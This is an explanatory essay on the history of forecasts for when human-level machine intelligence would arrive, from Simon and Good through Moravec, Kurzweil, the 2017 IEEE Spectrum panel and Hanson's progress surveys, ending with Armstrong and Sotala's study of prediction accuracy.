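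Simon never conceded the point. In an email exchange published as Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), a philosopher asked him for the reference. Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is defensible if they are read as a list of things computers would eventually do, without the deadline he gave in the talk.

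Simon's other well-known forecast is that machines would be able, "within twenty years", to do "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965). Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level machine intelligence, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But Simon expected this for an economic reason: machines would be technically capable of all work but would have less of an advantage in these jobs. As a forecast of what machines would be able to do by 1980, it was plainly wrong.

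I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, revised his date several times. Muehlhauser's quotations give this sequence:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone builds one within a century | 1972 to 1989, with 1979 in the middle |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before 2001 |
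| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take 10 years |

In 1962 Good argued that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building a baby's brain would then mostly require money, and a baby Newton's would cost only a little more. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Between 1962 and 1970 he changed his predicted date to one 16 years later, so the expected wait grew by eight years.

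The most quoted prediction of the period is probably not genuine. In a Life magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The article also gets Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Darrach describes watching the robot Shakey roll down a corridor at four miles an hour to push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers at the time.

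Even Minsky's undisputed statements were optimistic. In 1961 he thought machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016), and in 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation. Muehlhauser suggests that such confidence arose partly because many early researchers thought chess contained the essence of intelligence, so a program that played it well would be most of the way to a mind. Deep Blue later played world-class chess but could do nothing else.

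### Michie's survey of 1972

These forecasts came from a few famous people, and their colleagues were much more cautious. In a 1972 survey, published in 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

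The middle answer in Michie's survey fell between 1992 and 2022, while Life was reporting that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among AI researchers. The largest group chose a date after 2022, which was a more accurate forecast than those of Simon, Good or Minsky. The respondents gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether "more than 50 years" meant 60 years or never. Even so, nearly three-quarters of them expected to wait more than 20 years, which is evidence against the view, based on the famous quotations, that AI researchers always thought success was imminent.

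Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, said in 1977 that building such machines would take "five to 500 years" and require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins needed first.

### From the brain to a date

McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough and that only the theory was missing. His student Moravec disagreed. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s the laboratory's computer was far too slow even for simple stereo vision, so it could not possibly do the work of a whole nervous system. This led him to a method that most later forecasters of the singularity adopted:

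1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer needs to match the brain.
2. Plot how much computing a fixed sum of money has bought in the past, and extend the curve.
3. Read off the year when the curve reaches the brain's figure.

For the first step, Moravec's 1998 paper starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 10^9, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

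Moravec's estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimeter as the retina, and that efficient programs can reproduce what groups of neurons achieve without simulating each neuron. He checked the figure against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

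For the second step, Moravec reports that $1,000 bought a million instructions a second in 1990. Going from 10^6 to 10^14 is a factor of 100 million, or 26.6 doublings. The time per doubling had been two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months by the late 1990s. The date is therefore 1990 plus 26.6 times the doubling time. The table also shows the dates if the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction:

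| Instructions a second needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 2007 | 2015 | 2023 |
| 10^14 | 2017 | 2030 | 2043 |
| 10^17 | 2027 | 2045 | 2063 |

A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power amounts to about ten doublings, so it moves the date by only 10 to 20 years. This makes the method attractive, since nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of a thousand. The doubling time matters more, because the date shifts by 26 years between the fastest and slowest rates for the same brain estimate. Moravec expected the hardware to arrive in the 2020s, and machines to match people's strongest skills, such as movement and social interaction, by about 2048.

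His earlier dates show how much also depends on who pays:

| Forecast | Operations a second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 home computer | The 2020s |

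Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over this period, which accounts for about seven doublings, while cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 accounts for more than twenty. He changed the budget because no government had started an Apollo program for AI. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still thought ten years would be enough to close the gap between computers and brains.

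Vinge's forecast of a singularity between 2005 and 2030 was also based on the hardware trend. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. No singularity occurred before 2005, which fits his forecast, and 2030 is still ahead. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used similar reasoning to make the case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033.

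### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he counted connections between neurons instead of scaling up from the retina. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, but at one doubling a year, computers would close the gap in less than eight years. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this level around 2020 and allowed most of another decade for the software. He therefore chose 2029 as the date for a machine that matches human intelligence and passes a demanding Turing test.

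In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for human-level machine intelligence and put the singularity itself at 2045. He based the later date on hardware estimates too. He assumed 10^16 calculations a second per brain and 10 billion people, for a total of 10^26 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains combined.

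The year 2045 is mainly the point where a curve crosses a threshold Kurzweil chose, a factor of a billion, rather than a prediction of a particular event. A factor of a million would also be a profound change, and at one doubling a year it would come a decade earlier. Kurzweil was still giving both dates in 2017. By then, other people had begun to grade the shorter-range predictions in his 1999 book.

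### Will the curve continue?

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected that the argument for the singularity extends a trend without a reason to think it will last. Moore's law, the computing trend, had held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it, and they never denied that it would meet physical limits. He also disputed that technology in general was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change.

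Readers replied with long lists of inventions since the 1950s. The best answer came from a reader who said the lists hardly matter, because a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence and the main question is whether people can assemble enough computing power to produce a self-improving AI. That would take progress in one technology rather than all of them. This argument doesn't help Kurzweil much, since he argued for acceleration across technology as a whole.

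Moravec had already answered the point about physical limits. In the mid-1970s engineers gave detailed reasons why chips could not shrink much further, and similar articles appeared in 1996. The first warnings were wrong because research laboratories already had solutions, and he expected the same to happen again. This is a fair reply to claims that the limit is near, but it does not show that there is no limit. Some early respondents to Vinge added that even a small resistance term would remove the infinity from the mathematics.

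If the estimate of the brain's computing power is far too low, it matters much more when the hardware trend ends. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would match the brain's power in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of 10^10. If the trend continued, 33 more doublings would close that gap. But Vinge thought that in this case hardware progress would level off first, because people would be unable to automate the design work, and the singularity might never happen.

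### Is software the bottleneck?

Intelligent machines need software as well as fast hardware. Vinge conceded that developing the software would probably involve "lots of false starts", so he expected such machines to arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Other early commentators on the singularity added that if the software proved very hard to write, the machines would not arrive until somebody solved the problem or learned to copy a human brain into a computer.

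Moravec replied that slow hardware had made the software look harder than it was. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers worked with about a million instructions a second, which he reckoned was roughly an insect's brainpower. Their computing power stayed at that level because budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew as computers got cheaper. When that power began to double every year, machines soon learned to read text, recognize speech and follow roads. He also noticed that programmers were writing less of each program by hand, because programs on faster computers could learn from examples. Extra hardware could therefore replace some of the programming.

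This part of his argument has held up well. Developers of today's language models write a fairly short learning program and train it on enormous amounts of text, much as Turing proposed with his child machine. The learning programs required new ideas, so McCarthy was right that hardware alone would not be enough.

### The method after large training runs

Moravec's price forecast was close. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. Nvidia rates it at about 10^14 operations a second, which is Moravec's figure for the brain. However, the rest of the computer costs extra, and the card reaches that speed only on calculations it can do in parallel. On these figures, computing speed per dollar has doubled about every 16 months since 1990. Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 was too optimistic, since by the same measure even the 2025 card is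 200 times too slow to meet it.

But developers built the most capable AI systems without waiting for cheap home computers. Moravec had asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. In the same paper, he foresaw that large computers "at the factory" would do the training and that developers would copy the results into many smaller machines. This answers his question, because a company that can sell copies to millions of customers can afford to spend far more than $20 million on training. The training budget turned out to be closer to that of his 1974 Apollo project than to the price of a personal computer.

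The brain's speed has also proved a poor threshold for human-level machine intelligence, because it measures the computing needed to run a trained mind but not to train one. A brain working at 10^14 operations a second performs about 10^23 in its first 30 years. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 put that model's training at about 3 × 10^23 operations, three times as many. GPT-3 wrote fluent text but was far from matching people at most mental tasks. Either the brain does much more computing than Moravec thought, or it learns more from each operation than GPT-3 did, and this comparison is not enough to tell which.

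In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, revised the method to focus on training. Her "biological anchors" model uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system, and when somebody will be able to afford it. The results still depend heavily on the model's assumptions. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the model gave only a 3% chance that the necessary computing would be attainable by 2030 when some of its inputs came from superforecasters in a 2022 tournament.

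## 2010 to 2017: public forecasts from 2029 to several centuries away

Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 were the ones other forecasters argued about in the 2010s. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011. A few months later, in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* (2012), he wrote that he thought machines that match human intelligence were "centuries away".

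His main reason was that scientists had the wiring diagram of a roundworm's entire nervous system and still had no idea how the worm "thinks", so a human mind, billions of times more complex, seemed far out of reach. But this assumes that engineers have to understand a brain before they can match what it does. Today's language models learn from text, so their developers didn't need to understand the brain first.

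Shermer also distrusted forecasters who expect the biggest event in history within their own lifetimes, and wished someone would name a year like 2525. This objection questions the forecasters' motives rather than their evidence, and as a general charge it seems to be wrong. *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017), from AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, reports that people do not tend to predict AI near the end of their own expected lives.

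The headline of Live Science's 2013 round-up was that robots would overtake people by 2100, according to experts, but the experts did not all agree. Kurzweil repeated both of his dates. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, expected human-level AI this century and, even on his most pessimistic guess, within the lifetime of people already born. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, saw no sign that a singularity was close. The article gives no date from Robin Hanson, but he had written a year earlier that at least a century of work probably remained.

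Davis thought computers were far behind the average seven-year-old in common sense. A child knows that an overturned cup of coffee leaves a puddle, but he said a program would have to run a laborious simulation using the exact size and height of the cup. Language models now get the puddle right without the simulation, which Davis did not foresee. But he was describing the programs of 2013 and gave no date.

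### One question for ten technologists

For a special issue in June 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked ten technologists and futurists, "When will we have computers as capable as the brain?" Seven of them gave at least a rough time:

| Panelist | Answer | Calendar date | Basis stated in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | By 2029 | 2029 | None |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | "Soon" | None | Computing gets about ten times cheaper every five years |
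| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | A "small number of decades" is credible | None | Hardware is not far behind the brain, but algorithms are hard to predict |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | 20 to 50 years | 2037 to 2067 | Current techniques are too weak for hard problems in language and common sense |
| Martine Rothblatt, entrepreneur | This century | By 2100 | None |
| Robin Hanson, economist | A century or so with brain emulation, two to four centuries without | By about 2117, or 2217 to 2417 | None |
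| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Well over 100 years, maybe many hundred | After 2117 | None |

Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, gave no date. He said that a human brain also involves caring, empathy and innovation, which might elude machines for a long time. The published answers of Carver Mead, an emeritus professor at the California Institute of Technology, deal only with whether such machines worried him. (They didn't, because in his view technology had done far more good than harm over the past century.)

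Crowder (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the panel's beliefs were "all over the lot". Kurzweil's date was 12 years away, and the far end of Hanson's range was 400 years away.

### Different targets and different routes

The forecasts vary this widely partly because the panelists were predicting different things. Brooks rewrote the question to ask when computers or robots would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". Marcus named the much narrower ability to read, comprehend and reason about new situations as fluently as people do. Kurzweil meant that computers would match people in the areas where people were still better. Schmidhuber wrote mostly about raw computing power, which a machine can have without any useful software.

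If a program could read an unfamiliar legal case and reason about it as well as a good lawyer, it would come close to meeting Marcus's condition. Brooks's condition also requires people to recognize the program as conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

Brooks thought a machine as intelligent and conscious as a dog was 50 to 100 years away, which is 2067 at the earliest. Consciousness is one reason for the late date. Another is that Brooks, who has built robots for decades, expects machines to be slow to gain a dog's everyday abilities, such as finding its way around a cluttered house and knowing its owner's moods. Kurzweil and Schmidhuber expect such abilities to come with cheaper computing.

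Hanson's forecast depends on how the machine intelligence is built. In brain emulation, engineers would scan a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings on a computer. They would need very good scanners, accurate models of brain cells and a lot of computing power, but no theory of intelligence, because the copy would think as the original did. Without emulation, people would have to work out how to program or train a mind, which Hanson thought would take two to four times as long.

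He forecast about a century if brain emulation succeeds and two to four centuries if it does not, but he gave no probability that it would succeed. Readers can therefore quote either figure, depending on whether they expect brain scanning to work.

### Hanson's method: how far has each field come?

Hanson's longer figure comes from a simple calculation he had published five years before the panel. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and he made the estimate after presenting a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that over 20 years AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities, at least in the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. Several people at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

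If 5% of the distance takes 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years; at 10%, it takes 200 years. Both counts start in 1992, so 380 or 180 years remained in 2012, and human-level machine intelligence would arrive in 2392 or 2192. Hanson himself concluded more loosely that at "current rates of progress" the work would probably take at least another hundred years, and possibly many times that.

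He kept asking experts the same question until 2017. Some of their answers, with the wait each implies:

| Field | Expert and year | Covered in 20 years | Years still to go at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Past human level already | 0 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
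| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Less than 0.5% | More than 3,980 |

Changing the estimate from 1% to 2% halves the forecast, but nobody can measure the distance to human-level grasping precisely enough to tell the two apart.

The estimate also depends on which field is used. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* uses the median field, assuming that human-level AI arrives when that field reaches human level, and gets 372 years from 2020, or 2392 again. Human-level AI might come later than this, since a machine still below human level in half of these fields would hardly match people overall, or earlier, since one new technique might advance many fields together.

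The most damaging assumption was that the pace of progress was steady. In AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, all three answers reporting a steady pace date from 2012. From 2014 on, six answers mention a change of pace, and four of those report acceleration. Three of the experts who reported acceleration said it had begun only in the previous two to five years, which puts the start between 2011 and 2013. In those years deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to overtake other methods in computer vision. An average over 20 years consisted mostly of the slow years before that.

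A larger sample gave much shorter waits. In 2016 AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers, asking how far their field had come since they entered it. The median of 107 answers implied human-level AI 36 years after 2020. Newcomers and veterans disagreed sharply:

| Time in the field | Answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
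| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

Two-thirds of all respondents said progress was speeding up. AI Impacts offers two explanations for the gap between newcomers and veterans. If most of the progress was recent, newcomers may have judged the current pace better because they had fewer years to look back on. Alternatively, they may have overrated the work they had just seen.

Progress in language since then favors the first explanation. Cardie gave language the largest share of any field still short of human level, and extrapolating linearly from her answer gives human level in 2093. Henry Kautz gave it only 10% in 2016, although he had noticed faster progress in the previous five years, and the same extrapolation from his answer gives 2196. By 2025 a language model had passed a five-minute Turing test. Conversation is only part of language processing, but a field with 80 or 180 years of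 work left should not have got that far in about a decade.

Extrapolating from "current rates of progress" is also a problem because those rates include the effect of cheaper computing. By Schmidhuber's figures, computing gets 10,000 times cheaper every 20 years. If each 5% of the distance needs another factor of 10,000, the remaining 95% needs 19 such factors, or 10^76. No computer could ever supply that, and the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, shows that human-level intelligence doesn't need it. So either progress will slow once computing stops getting cheaper, or the experts' percentages can't be extrapolated linearly.

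Suppose instead that the distance covered doubles every ten years. Then 5% in 2012 becomes 10% in 2022, 20% in 2032 and 80% in 2052, and the field reaches human level in about 2055 rather than 2392. The experts' answers don't rule this out, because the field would have covered 5% by 2012 in either case.

The method gives dates that are too early because experts underestimate how much work remains. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* points out that each success, from image recognition to the bar exam, shows researchers that "human-level AI" involves more than they had thought. An expert who says today that a field has come 10% of the way may later decide that it had come only 5%. Hanson tried to limit a related bias by asking about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, which stops experts from redefining the field around its successes. Asking this way also leaves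 out any field that did not exist then.

### Schmidhuber's method: the price of computing

Schmidhuber bases his "soon" on a trend that he traces back to Konrad Zuse, who built the first working program-controlled computer in 1941. It did roughly one operation a second. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, a given sum buys 10^15 times as much after 75 years, which is the "million billion" in his answer. The price of Zuse's machine would therefore have bought about 10^15 operations a second in 2016.

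Turning this into a date requires an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Schmidhuber said that 10 billion human brains together probably cannot do more than 10^30 meaningful operations a second, or at most 10^20 each. Five more tenfold increases would reach 10^20 in about 2041. In the same feature, Bostrom suggested 10^16 or 10^18 for the cortex, which would give 2021 or 2031. Matching all 10 billion brains at Schmidhuber's upper limit would take another 50 years, which is long for what he called "a few decades later".

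His trend is a better guide than Moore's law, which concerns only the number of transistors on a chip, because it has continued through several changes of technology. But nobody has shown that it will continue through the next one, and the bigger gap is in the software. *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a reply to Kurzweil summarized in AI Impacts' guide, argues that none of the routes to the software will succeed by 2045. Schmidhuber answered that researchers already knew how to build AIs with curiosity and creativity that pursue their own goals, and that "this will scale". He may be right, but this is a separate claim that the price of computing does not support.

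Bostrom treated hardware and algorithms as separate questions. He thought hardware would roughly match the human brain before long but that algorithms were harder to predict, and he left wide uncertainty in both directions. This was probably a fairer account of what anyone knew in 2017 than the forecast of 2029.

### What the panelists have said since

Kurzweil has kept his 2029 date. In a 2026 podcast interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said that 2026 would bring many things that "remind us of AGI" but people would not be convinced until perhaps 2027 or 2028.

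Kurzweil's reasons have changed more than his date has. In 1999 he arrived at 2029 by allowing most of a decade for software after cheap computers had matched the brain. On the radio program Science Friday, he described 2029 as the year when computing would reach about a trillion calculations a second, which he thought human abilities required. This account doesn't include the extra time for software. His trend is nearly the same as Schmidhuber's. Kurzweil's 75-quadrillion-fold gain since 1939 is 56 doublings, or one about every year and a half, and Schmidhuber's tenfold gain every five years works out to about the same rate.

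He has also defined the target in more than one way. ZME Science quotes him as saying that AI will match the most skilled humans "in most respects" by 2029, with perhaps a few more years needed for skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. According to TWiT, a technology podcast network, he defines AGI as matching an expert in every field at once. An AI that matched the best humans in most skills but wrote bad screenplays would meet the first definition but not the second.

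Brooks has been the most systematic about checking his predictions. On January 1, 2018, half a year after the panel, he published a list of dated predictions that he promised to review every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

That is a good record on the whole, but he words many of his predictions in a way that makes them hard to get wrong. He predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he is wrong only if it happens sooner. He also takes credit for predicting that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, because large language models emerged in 2023, though he explains in the same review that these models are built on deep-learning networks. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would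 be language models.

He has not changed his predictions about minds. In his mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) still expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He lists a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does as "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. The 2048 date is a lower limit for a robot that only has to seem like a dog, so it does not contradict the later date he gave the panel.

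He also gave the panel a nearer-term forecast that within 20 years most baby boomers would have robotic devices at home to help them stay independent. This now looks doubtful unless robot vacuum cleaners count as such devices. By 2026 he had seen no solid demonstration of a robot that could do even one of the main physical jobs, such as helping somebody out of bed, and he blamed himself for expecting governments and companies to fund the research.

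In late 2025 Marcus ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 had come true. Whether he is right about 2026 depends on the definition of AGI. No system can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but the claim that the best models match the median human on most cognitive tasks is no longer easy to dismiss.

Marcus is also more specific than he was in 2017 about how AGI could be reached. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that pure language models will not reach AGI unless developers combine them with symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic), and says AI companies have quietly begun to do this. If a combined system reached AGI next year, his date would be wrong even though he had been right about the method.

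By November, Marcus's main complaint was about money and reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) grants that the models may be getting better but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That could be true whenever human-level machine intelligence arrives, because a technology can work and still lose its investors money.

Hanson's forecasts have stayed at the far end of the range. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought the AI boom looked no different from earlier ones. He also distrusted researchers who say "50 years", because rephrasing the question changes their answers. His own method has the same weakness, since a percentage of progress toward human level is at least as abstract as a date.

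Hanson later told The Blaze that he had wide uncertainty but was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years", and would be happy to bet on it. His style of argument still came up in 2025, when a guest in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast transcript, said that AI had automated only a very small fraction of the economy, and that extending that trend, as Hanson likes to do, would give a forecast of centuries. The guest did not endorse that forecast, but thought that extending the impressive recent trends to 2027 or 2030 was no more reliable.

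### What events have settled

Every panelist who gave a year chose 2029 or later, so the absence of human-level machine intelligence in 2026 is as consistent with Kurzweil's forecast as with Brooks's.

The pace of progress is a better way to distinguish these forecasts. Marcus's 2017 range for fluent reading and reasoning began in 2037, but leading models already handle unfamiliar documents about as fluently as most people, though less reliably. Hanson's linear projection has failed for language. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. This makes a forecast of steady progress of a few percent every 20 years hard to defend. It doesn't establish the 2029 forecast, because robots have not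 kept up with language models, and several of the panelists' definitions include physical abilities.

None of the panelists could have been expected to foresee the main cause. As Brooks notes, *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that made large language models possible, first appeared in June 2017, the same month as the special issue. Marcus came closest when he said that more powerful techniques would eventually arrive. He thought they might be fairly different from the existing ones, though, and language models are still neural networks.

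Kurzweil's date can be tested in about three years. A machine that arrived early could refute Brooks's "well over 100 years" at any time, but nobody can confirm his forecast before 2117, when the participants in the argument will probably all be dead. Hanson's "two to four centuries" has the same problem. His offer of a thirty-year bet partly solves it, because people now alive could collect. Schmidhuber's "soon" is harder to test than Brooks's or Hanson's forecast because he gave no deadline.

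## 2012 to 2016: the first studies of how good the predictions were

By 2012 people had been predicting dates for human-level machine intelligence for about sixty years, long enough for researchers to study the predictions as a group. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Many, such as arguments that AI is impossible, gave no date, but 95 gave some idea of when human-level machine intelligence would arrive.

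To compare these 95, Armstrong turned each into a single year by the following rules:

- For a range of years, he took the midpoint.
- For a year with a 50% chance attached, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the answer of the median expert.
- For a forecast of AI somewhat below or far above human level, he took the date as it stood, since the list had about as many of one kind as of the other.
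- For vague phrases such as "within thirty years", he read the surrounding text and used his judgment.

The vague phrases cause the most trouble. AI Impacts (2015) points out that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart. AI Impacts later removed doubtful entries, leaving 65, and looked for the first year in which each person seemed to think AI more likely than not. These changes moved the median date from 2030 to 2037 and the average from 2046 to 2067.

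Armstrong and Sotala reported four main findings. The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasts 50 years apart were common, even among experts. The dates also clustered 16 to 25 years after the predictions were made, the range chosen by 34 of the 95 forecasters. Experts appeared to choose that range about as often as non-experts (21 of 62 against 13 of 33). Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and the time between making the prediction and the predicted date looked much the same for these as for the rest.

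AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds weak evidence that predicted dates cluster around 20 years ahead, and little evidence that a bias is the cause. A popular explanation for the clustering is that 20 years is convenient for forecasters, because it is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that they will have retired before anyone can check. The clustering is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

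### When experts deserve trust

Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at the data. Psychologists who study expertise, including James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, had found that an expert's accuracy depends heavily on the type of task. Experts do well on repetitive problems that they can break into parts and analyze objectively, especially when they quickly learn whether they were right. They do badly on unique problems where they get this feedback late or never.

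Someone who predicted in 1990 that human-level machine intelligence would arrive in 2030 still can't check that prediction 36 years later, whereas a weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out in a day and can adjust the next forecast. No such machine has existed before, so forecasters also have no earlier cases to practice on. Armstrong and Sotala found only one clearly favorable feature of this kind of forecasting, which is that people expect some errors in it.

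Individual forecasters can improve their predictions by dividing the problem into parts, building a model of each part and making short-range predictions along the way. Experts are often better at designing a simple model than at making the forecast themselves, so Armstrong and Sotala recommend giving more weight to forecasts that come with a model.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that will succeed if people put in enough time and money, and managers can estimate it fairly well. Insight requires a new idea, which nobody can schedule. They give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, because mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. Forecasters who rely on the price of computing treat human-level machine intelligence as grind, but Armstrong and Sotala complain that they often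 don't show that no new insight is needed.

This theory gives good reason to distrust the dates, but it doesn't show whether they are too early or too late, or by how much. AI Impacts accepts that AI looks like a subject on which experts predict badly, but has not tried to measure how badly.

### The spreadsheet error

The finding that attracted the most attention, that experts do no better than laypeople, rested on a mistake. AI Impacts found that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. The closest match was "expert authority", one of eight labels for how each person had reached a prediction. It seems to have marked predictions that relied on an expert's unexplained judgment. The label appeared on 62 entries, which matched the number of experts in the study. Sotala thought it must have been mistaken for a label identifying experts, and both authors agreed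 that the finding was an error.

As a result, an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 Life article about Shakey, counted as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. These repeated names made up only a little over a tenth of the data, so they don't explain the whole result, but the groups were too mixed to support any conclusion about expertise.

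AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters by occupation. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000, and Armstrong worked out how far ahead each group tended to look:

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
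| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 41 | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

So experts and laypeople did differ, by about 50 years if "experts" means AI researchers outside the small field of AGI. The groups are tiny, so a median of six predictions could easily change with one more. The table also can't show which group is right.

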